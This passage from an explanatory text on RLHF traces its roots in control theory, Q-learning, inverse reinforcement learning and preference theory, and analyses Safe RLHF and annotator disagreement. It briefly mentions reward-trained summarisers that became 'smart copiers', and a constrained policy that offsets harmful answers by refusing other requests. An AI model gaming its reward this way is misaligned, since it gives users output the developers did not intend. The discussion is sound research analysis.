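$$J = \sum_t \left(x_t^2 + \rho\, u_t^2\right).$$

For a heated room, $x_t$ could be the number of degrees away from the desired temperature and $u_t$ the power of the heater. The designer chooses $\rho$, which sets how heavily power use counts relative to discomfort. A higher $\rho$ gives a colder room and a smaller heating bill. Because the designer decides what the true cost is, nobody has to discover it.

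The difficulty is that an action taken now changes which actions are possible later. In the mid-1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed a way to handle this, called dynamic programming. The version with chance events uses a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $s$ that the system can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
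- a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for each such step;
- a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $k$ steps away count $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that anyone can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. Bellman's equation defines it in terms of itself:

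$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, V^*(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Engineers who work with costs instead of rewards use the same equation but take a minimum instead of a maximum, because a cost of 3 is a reward of −3.

A hypothetical delivery robot has to cross a site in two moves using as little battery charge as possible, with no discounting. Its first move can be through a courtyard, which uses 1 unit of charge, or along a corridor, which uses 3. The courtyard leads to a ramp that is equally likely to be dry or icy, and the corridor leads to a door. Bellman's method works backwards from the end.

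| State | Cost of each option | Lowest expected cost from here |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ramp | Climb: 2. Go round: 6 | 2 |
| Icy ramp | Climb: 8. Go round: 6 | 6 |
| Door | Go through: 1 | 1 |
| Start | Courtyard: 1 + (½ × 2 + ½ × 6) = 5. Corridor: 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |

The corridor is the better choice, although its first step costs three times as much. The robot doesn't have to list every complete route, because one number for each later state is enough to account for the future. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of quantities needed to describe the system. Ten quantities, each with ten possible values, give ten billion states. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

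Bellman had published his equation by 1957, but Lambert and colleagues credit the idea of estimating future reward to Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's 1960 work on analog circuits. Widrow and Hoff's system learned from examples with known right answers, not from rewards.

Text generation fits Bellman's framework easily. If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and adding a token determines the next state. If the whole response counts as one action, as is usual in RLHF, the problem reduces to picking the response with the highest reward.

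### Reward: from hungry cats to Q-learning

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats first escaped by accident, but over repeated trials they escaped more quickly. In 1911 he stated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did just before something satisfying, and less likely to repeat what it did just before discomfort. Thorndike also held that greater satisfaction strengthens the habit more, so he treated reward as a matter of degree, though he had no unit for measuring it. In the 1930s B. F. Skinner built his experiments on the same principle, giving rats food for pressing a lever.

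Computer scientists borrowed the idea early. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine that would make tentative choices at random, keep them after a "pleasure" signal and cancel them after a "pain" signal. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a learner for noughts and crosses out of matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stood for moves. He drew a bead to choose each move, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he had used or took some away, depending on the result. Every move in a winning game gained beads, including the bad ones. In 1961 Marvin Minsky gave the name "credit-assignment problem" to the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the decisions that led to it. RLHF has the same problem when it gives one score to a response of several hundred tokens.

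Most researchers then moved to learning from examples with known answers. In 1972 Harry Klopf objected that this approach left out the drive to get something from the environment, which he saw as essential to behaviour. His argument persuaded Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who spent the following decades developing trial-and-error learning into a research field.

Sutton's main contribution, temporal-difference learning, also has roots in animal psychology. An animal that hears a click before every meal will eventually work for the click alone, because the click predicts food. In the same way, a program can learn from a change in its own forecast without waiting for the final result. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and then at 40% one move later, it can lower the first estimate immediately. Sutton set out the general method in 1988. Lambert and colleagues name backgammon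 in the 1990s as its first successful application, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the same idea by 1959.

Until the late 1980s this work had little contact with Bellman's. In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins recalls how he came to connect them. He met Sutton at a conference in 1987, after asking a question about animal learning, and Sutton gave him some papers. One described an algorithm that could balance a pole but seemed unrelated to any theory. Watkins later found a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, whose methods assumed that the user already knew every probability and reward. He asked what an animal in a Markov decision process could learn if it knew none of them.

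His answer was Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose the delivery robot has no information about the ice and currently estimates the courtyard's value at −4. It tries the courtyard, receives a reward of −1, and finds an icy ramp that it values at −6. The total is −7, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate falls to −4.3. After many trips, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the estimate settles at −5, the value that Bellman's method gives, although the robot never learns how often the ramp is icy.

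Q-learning appeared in the thesis Watkins submitted in May 1989, though Lambert and colleagues date it by a 1992 paper. In that later paper, Watkins and Peter Dayan repaired a gap in the proof that the estimates converge. Reward and cost had become the same quantity with opposite signs by the time Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a "direct approach to the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems", with Q-learning as their example.

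### Learning the reward from people

In all this work, somebody supplies the reward and the machine searches for good behaviour. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem for control systems by asking whether there is a cost for which a given working controller is the best possible one. For linear systems with quadratic costs, he found that such a cost exists for only some stable controllers.

Stuart Russell posed the corresponding problem for reinforcement learning in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an agent act and tries to infer the reward the agent is pursuing. Many rewards always fit the data. An observer who sees the delivery robot take the corridor learns only that the corridor's expected cost is no higher than the courtyard's. The corridor's cost could be 4 and the courtyard's 5, or 4 and 500.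 A cost of zero for every route also fits, because all routes are then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for simple rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought the problem closer to the statistics of choice by assuming that people don't always act optimally but are more likely to follow courses of action with higher rewards. In their model, when each action has only one possible result, the probability of a course of action $\tau$ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. This is Luce's rule with whole courses of action as the options. If there are only two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

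Inverse reinforcement learning had its best-known success with model helicopters, which Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng trained to fly aerobatic manoeuvres from a human pilot's demonstrations. Other researchers asked people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, a person watches the program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it will lead. The predictor is effectively a reward model, though it scores single moves and learns from ratings.

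Researchers next turned to comparisons. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag built a program that showed an expert its latest behaviour, asked whether this was better than its best so far, and used the answers to estimate the quality of new behaviours. By 2017 there was enough such research for Christian Wirth and colleagues to publish a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, which sorted the methods by what each one learns from the comparisons. Some learn a policy directly, as DPO now does. Others learn to predict which of two options a person would prefer, as many generative reward models do. A third group learns a utility function that scores each option separately, as the standard reward model does. The 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues belongs to this third group. The main alternatives in RLHF therefore existed in outline before anyone applied them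 to large language models.

### Why RLHF drew little on inverse reinforcement learning

Fitting a reward model to human choices is similar to inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer a reward from what people do. Yet the RLHF literature seldom mentions the older field. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, attributes this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method, not to any finding that inverse reinforcement learning fails.

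Learning a reward from comparisons had practical advantages over inverse reinforcement learning, which usually needs demonstrations from someone who is good at the task. Nobody could demonstrate the simulated robot's backflip. Many of the early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also needed a lot of computation, because they had to solve a new reinforcement learning problem every time they updated the estimated reward. A reward model can learn from comparisons by ordinary supervised training, without running the policy.

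These reasons are weaker for language models. People can demonstrate good answers, and developers already collect such demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Some older algorithms also needed a model of how actions change the world, but for text that model is trivial, since each action adds a token. Imitation is still much simpler than inferring a reward from the same demonstrations, so developers would need evidence that the extra work is worthwhile. Lambert calls for more comparison of the two approaches and for work on scaling inverse reinforcement learning to open-ended conversation.

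DPO relies on a formula that solves a version of the problem Ng and Russell posed, which is to recover the reward from the optimal policy. The delivery robot's choice of the corridor shows only which route is better, because the robot always takes the best one. A policy trained with a KL penalty spreads its probability over many responses, so its probabilities also show how far apart the responses' scores are.

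## Are costs, rewards and preferences interchangeable?

Costs and rewards are mathematically interchangeable, since they differ only in sign. Turning preferences into rewards is a bigger step because it relies on assumptions about people. Lambert and colleagues argue that costs, rewards and preferences differ in kind, and that RLHF uses the optimisation methods of control engineering without the conditions that made them reliable. An engineer's cost function is fixed and defines success, so the best controller is the one with the lowest cost. People's preferences change with time and setting, and a reward model only estimates them.

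Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions, which are explicit premises in the academic literature, and six presumptions, which are common practices that developers rarely spell out. Six of the ten carry most of the argument:

- Reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions.
- A higher score means better behaviour.
- All preferences can be quantified and measured.
- Pairwise choices are an adequate basis for human values.
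- RLHF extracts preferences uniformly across situations.
- Reward models stay effective when preferences shift over time and between contexts.

Lambert and colleagues write that most reward or cost functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour, "whereas models of human preferences cannot". This is mathematically wrong. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so at least one has the highest score, and the objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution. But RLHF doesn't guarantee that people would want this optimum. The models that Ziegler and colleagues trained to summarise became "smart copiers", which shows that a higher score doesn't always mean the behaviour developers intended.

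### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires

The usual justification for a scalar reward is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which assumes four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states them for gambles over outcomes. $A \succeq B$ means that a person considers $A$ at least as good as $B$.

- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both.
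- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- Independence: for any $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succeq B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, there is a probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between $B$ and the gamble $pA + (1-p)C$.

Independence is the least obvious. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.

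Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ gives better gambles higher numbers and gives each gamble the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Changing these doesn't affect the ratios between differences in utility, so if one improvement is worth ten times as much as another on one valid scale, it is worth ten times as much on all of them.

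The theorem extends to language models, because a model that samples its responses offers a gamble for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that a developer's preferences between whole models meet the four axioms exactly when some score $r$ ranks the models by

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

The score is unique up to one positive factor shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine these constants either, but they don't affect which responses maximise the average score. The factor must be the same for every prompt, so the score has to measure improvements on different prompts in the same unit. The theorem therefore supports RLHF's practice of maximising an average score, provided the scores come from choices that reveal how much each improvement matters.

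### Consistency is not importance

Bradley-Terry scores measure how much people agree, so maximising the average score can favour trivial improvements over serious ones. Suppose 99% of people prefer a clean text to one with a typing error, which gives a score gap of 4.60. On a medical question where the mistake is hard to spot, only 60% prefer the sound advice to the dangerous advice, which gives a gap of 0.405. A policy that corrects one typing error but gives dangerous advice on eleven such questions would then outscore a policy that leaves the error but gives sound advice every time, because the eleven gaps add up to only 4.46.

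Gambles would give a different scale. Offer someone who understands the medical question a choice between sound advice with a typing error, for certain, and a clean text that has a probability $q$ of being dangerous. If the person is indifferent at $q = 0.001$, then

$$u(\text{sound, clean}) - u(\text{sound, typo}) = 0.001\,\big[u(\text{sound, clean}) - u(\text{dangerous, clean})\big].$$

The medical mistake is therefore 1,000 times as important as the typing error, but the Bradley-Terry scores make the typing error eleven times as important as the medical mistake. The two scales would agree if the random part of people's judgements had the same size, measured in utility, for every pair, but the standard procedure does not ensure this. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the problem remains even if everyone can spot both faults, because people would then choose almost unanimously in both comparisons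 and the two faults would look equally important.

Their proof that comparisons can't be enough uses two models and two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt, and the second is better on the other. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

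One study asked labelers how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took about 6 to 10% longer than plain choices. In one test, labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. Plain comparisons were therefore a good guide most of the time, at least for choices this small. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler whatever it buys.

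Comparisons can also mislead when one approach is never the best but always good. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a model that can't tell in advance which approach a prompt needs, so it has to use the same one for every prompt. The numbers below illustrate this case.

| Approach | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Pairwise wins |
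|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quickly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Use a special trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Checking every step has the highest total value, but answering quickly wins more comparisons. Standard RLHF in effect counts those wins, so it would favour the quick answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can't rule out such losses. For any pretrained model and training algorithm, there is some goal for which the best achievable result beats the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches. This is a worst case, and they expect it to matter less for following instructions than for reasoning, where labelers may mark down a model for rechecking work that was already correct.

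### When is a single reward enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is reinforcement learning's version of the claim that all preferences can be quantified. It holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what this requires. The four axioms give a utility for each complete history of observations and actions, and the reward for a step could be the change in utility it brings. But computing that reward may require remembering everything that came before, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

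A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. Suppose the same step $t$ comes before two possible continuations, $A$ and $B$. The step may shrink the difference in their value, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair of continuations:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a Markov reward with such a discount if and only if they meet all five axioms.

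A preference for consistency breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose a response has two sentences and should use either British spelling in both or American spelling in both. Let $f$ be the reward for the first sentence and $g$ the reward for the second, each computed without looking at the other sentence. If both consistent responses get the highest possible total $M$, then

$$f_B + g_B = f_A + g_A = M, \quad \text{so} \quad (f_B + g_A) + (f_A + g_B) = 2M.$$

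The two mixed responses also average $M$, and since neither can exceed $M$, both must equal it, so no such reward can favour consistency. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that tasks of this kind exist. One example is an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction it picks. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given task or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting they tried, some randomly generated tasks in small environments had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

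The limit described in this work hardly affects standard RLHF, although Lambert and colleagues cite it as a difficulty. A reward model scores the whole response, so it can reward consistent spelling. The limit matters more when developers reward each step separately, or when quality depends on things outside the text, such as an earlier conversation or what the user does with the advice.

Completeness is a more serious problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equal, adding a hundred dollars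 to one would make it the better option, but for many people it wouldn't.

Labelers still have to choose between two such responses. If their choices split evenly, the reward model gives both the same score, as it would if people were indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that keep the difference, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number. But they acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and any practical replacement would have to be compact too.

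### What a choice reveals about a preference

Economists have long disagreed about whether choices reveal preferences. Revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference as a formal summary of them. Amartya Sen rejected this approach. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two looks inconsistent to an observer who knows nothing about manners. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people may have to choose before they have finished making up their minds.

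Both points apply to labelers. Someone who picks a refusal over a detailed answer may think the refusal is better, or may be following the written instructions, and the recorded choice is the same either way. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by separating the goals people express from their behaviour in pursuing them. That defence doesn't help RLHF much, because a reward model learns from behaviour, namely the labelers' choices.

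People also have preferences about their preferences. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that economics should take these into account, and Lambert and colleagues cite him for the view that preferences about preferences make preferences prohibitively hard to measure. A writer may enjoy praise for a weak draft but wish they preferred criticism. If the writer is asked to compare a flattering review with a critical one, their choice records only the enjoyment. According to Bianchi's *Shifting Values* (2016), Hirschman regarded a change of taste that follows from reflecting on one's preferences as a change in values, different from an unreflective change.

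Preferences also shift without reflection. Lambert and colleagues ask whether judging many examples in a row changes a labeler's preferences. They point out that training treats the judgements as independent, but they don't measure the effect. Developers can deal with gradual drift by collecting new comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week. When someone's earlier and later preferences conflict, new data don't settle which should count, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is then unclear what aligning a system with that person means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that current methods still treat preferences as static.

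Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many of these problems arise because people construct preferences from reasons. A labeler may choose a short answer because it is accurate. The comparison records the choice without the reason, so the reward model could learn to reward brevity instead. The written critiques used to train some generative reward models can supply part of the missing reasoning.

### A reward model as an instrument

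Developers can reply that a reward model only has to produce a better assistant, not represent anyone's values. Lambert calls this attitude "empirical alignment", which means improving performance on specific skills without measuring how well the model matches specific values. In their 2023 critique, Lambert and colleagues accept part of this reply. They chose the term "reward model" because developers use these networks as optimisation targets, not as accurate representations of human values.

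The reply has good evidence behind it. A faulty theory of preference didn't stop InstructGPT from beating GPT-3 in labelers' judgements.

But many evaluations are themselves pairwise comparisons, so they can share the reward model's faults. In Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, ordinary DPO favoured the response people preferred in 51.1% of held-out comparisons, and the version trained on prices did so in 51.6%. Weighting each comparison by what labelers would pay raised the figures to 52.8% and 56.7%. A simple count of wins would have missed most of this difference. The weights favour the version trained on prices because they are the same kind of judgement, but weights from a language model gave a similar gap of 3 points.

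Good results also support a reward model only for the kinds of task developers have tested it on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Summarising a Reddit post in 48 tokens is such a task. The choice of scale matters more for a general assistant, which has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

### Safe RLHF: keeping cost and reward apart

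One approach is to have labelers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses on each quality and to mark each response as harmful or safe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Workers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

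The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness data train a cost model $C$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a response that workers marked as harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so the cost scale has a meaningful zero point, unlike the reward scale. Without one, a limit on the cost would be arbitrary.

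The policy then maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0.$$

The developer chooses $d$, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. Training also includes the usual KL penalty. To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

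$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d\big)\Big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy maximises a single score, $R - \lambda C$. Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer might have a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined scores are 2.6 and −0.6, so training favours the detailed answer. At $\lambda = 1$, they are −1 and 3, so training favours the refusal, with the order changing at $\lambda = 0.5$.

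The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the rule as

$$\log \lambda_{\text{new}} = \log \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is a running estimate of how far the average cost is above the limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an excess of 2 raises the weight to 1.22. If the cost is 2 below the limit, the weight falls to 0.82 and training turns back towards helpfulness.

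Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts, many of which people had written to provoke harm, fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means people would judge it more helpful than the original about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80% of the time. Each round also added new comparisons and, from the second round on, new attacks by researchers, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

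The comparison with fixed weights is a better test. The team trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. High and low values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, a fixed weight could do equally well, because with a KL penalty and exact optimisation, the best policy within the cost limit is also the best policy for $R - \lambda^* C$, for some fixed $\lambda^*$. The seven values may have missed $\lambda^*$, or adjusting the weight may improve training itself.

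In Safe RLHF, one unit of cost can therefore be exchanged for $\lambda^*$ units of reward, but $\lambda^*$ depends on the prompts, the reference policy and the cost limit. No fixed utility function can replace the limit in every situation because, as Bowling and colleagues show, goals with constraints can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the average cost must not exceed zero. A detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2.

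| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the detailed answer | 3 | 2 | No |
| Always the cautious answer | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Detailed answer half the time, refusal half the time | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Cautious answer half the time, refusal half the time | 0.5 | −1.5 | Yes |

The cautious answer is preferred to the detailed one because the detailed one breaks the limit. Mixing each answer with refusals reverses that preference, which violates the independence axiom. The example also shows a practical weakness, since a policy can offset harmful answers by refusing other requests. Dai and colleagues first defined the limit for each response separately, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

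Later methods change how the limit works. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average cost, and SafeDPO drops the reinforcement learning. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

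*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit, and proposes a version that does. Any such guarantee applies to a network's predicted cost. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched workers' "harmful" or "safe" labels 85.8% of the time.

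## Whose preferences does a single score represent?

Crowdworkers disagreed on about a third of comparisons even when Dai and colleagues had them judge helpfulness and safety separately. A standard reward model merges these judgements into one score per response. Merging cancels out people's mistakes, but when people want different things, it also determines how their preferences are weighed against each other, by a rule that few developers choose deliberately.

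### How much do people disagree?

The best-known RLHF papers from 2020 to 2022 report that people comparing two responses agree roughly 60 to 80% of the time, whereas choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Two newer benchmarks, *HREF* (2024) and *RMB* (2024), give similar figures for helpfulness.

| Source | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with one another | 72% |
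| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who produced the training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| | Labelers who produced none of it, with one another | 77.3% |
| | Reward models with the labelers they learned from | 72.4% |
| | Reward models with other labelers | 69.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| *HREF* | Annotators with one another, 11 kinds of task | 67.0% |
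| *RMB* | Annotators with one another, helpfulness | 70% |
| | Annotators with one another, harmlessness | 86% |

Later papers sometimes misreport the 63% as agreement among crowdworkers, as Wang, He and colleagues do in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The same paper lists three older reward models that scored between 59.6% and 62.8% on the human-preference part of PPE, another benchmark. *AltRA-Test* (2026) finds a human agreement score below 0.2 on most of its datasets of preferences about generated output, but that score is not a percentage and can't be compared with the figures in the table.

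Disagreement limits how accurate any single score can be. If 84% of people favour the more popular response in every pair, two randomly chosen people agree 73% of the time, and a reward model that always picks the popular response matches a randomly chosen person 84% of the time. But people also agree 73% of the time if they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and in that case no reward model can match a randomly chosen person more than 73% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models, which were 72.4% accurate, could therefore have been at the maximum possible accuracy or well below it.

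Small groups of people supplied the preferences behind these scores. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

Some disagreement is error. When Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. The majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' judgments 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels.

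Error explains much less of the disagreement over open-ended requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Excluding cases where everyone was nearly indifferent, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample of these pairs that the researchers sorted by hand, length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators could choose either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one without making a mistake.

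### What happens when a majority cares less

Suppose 51% of people mildly prefer response A and 49% strongly prefer response B. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.51}{0.49} = 0.04.$$

A gets the higher score. But if A is better by 1 unit for each person in the 51% majority and B is better by 10 units for each person in the 49% minority, B is better on average by $0.49 \times 10 - 0.51 \times 1 = 4.39$ units per person.

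A weak KL penalty magnifies even a narrow majority. With a reward gap of 0.04 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.01$ gives A 98% of the time. Developers often make matters worse by replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard. The data then record only that A won, and training can widen the reward gap without limit.

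*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the grant. The reward model can't learn that the answer should depend on income, because nobody recorded the labelers' incomes. The paper calls such missing information hidden context.

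### A cycle that no scores can reproduce

Three annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still produce contradictory majorities.

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators compare responses A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts an even split on each pair.

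If labelers instead compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted score drops by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, from A to B and again from B to C. The model then predicts that 80% of people would choose A over C, but only a third would. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected comparisons for.

### Pooled training is a voting rule

The Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, ranks candidates by how often they beat the others on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons does the same. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It rests on the property that Zermelo found in his chess ratings, that at the best fit predicted and actual win rates are equal on average:

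$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a random response to the same prompt and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, so a real network only approximates the rule.

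Borda's rule can overrule a majority. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the top score although 60% of the annotators prefer A to it, and the fitted model wrongly predicts that 58% would choose B over A. Whether this is a fault is debatable. B is a reasonable compromise because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues report the classic objection that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

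Replacing individual votes with majority labels changes the winner: A now beats both B and C, so training ranks it first. This follows a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each candidate wins. In this example, a developer who uses majority labels to clean the data also changes which response the policy learns to write.

Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three annotators who like A best falsely rank B last, A's average win rate stays at 60% and B's falls to 40%, so A wins.

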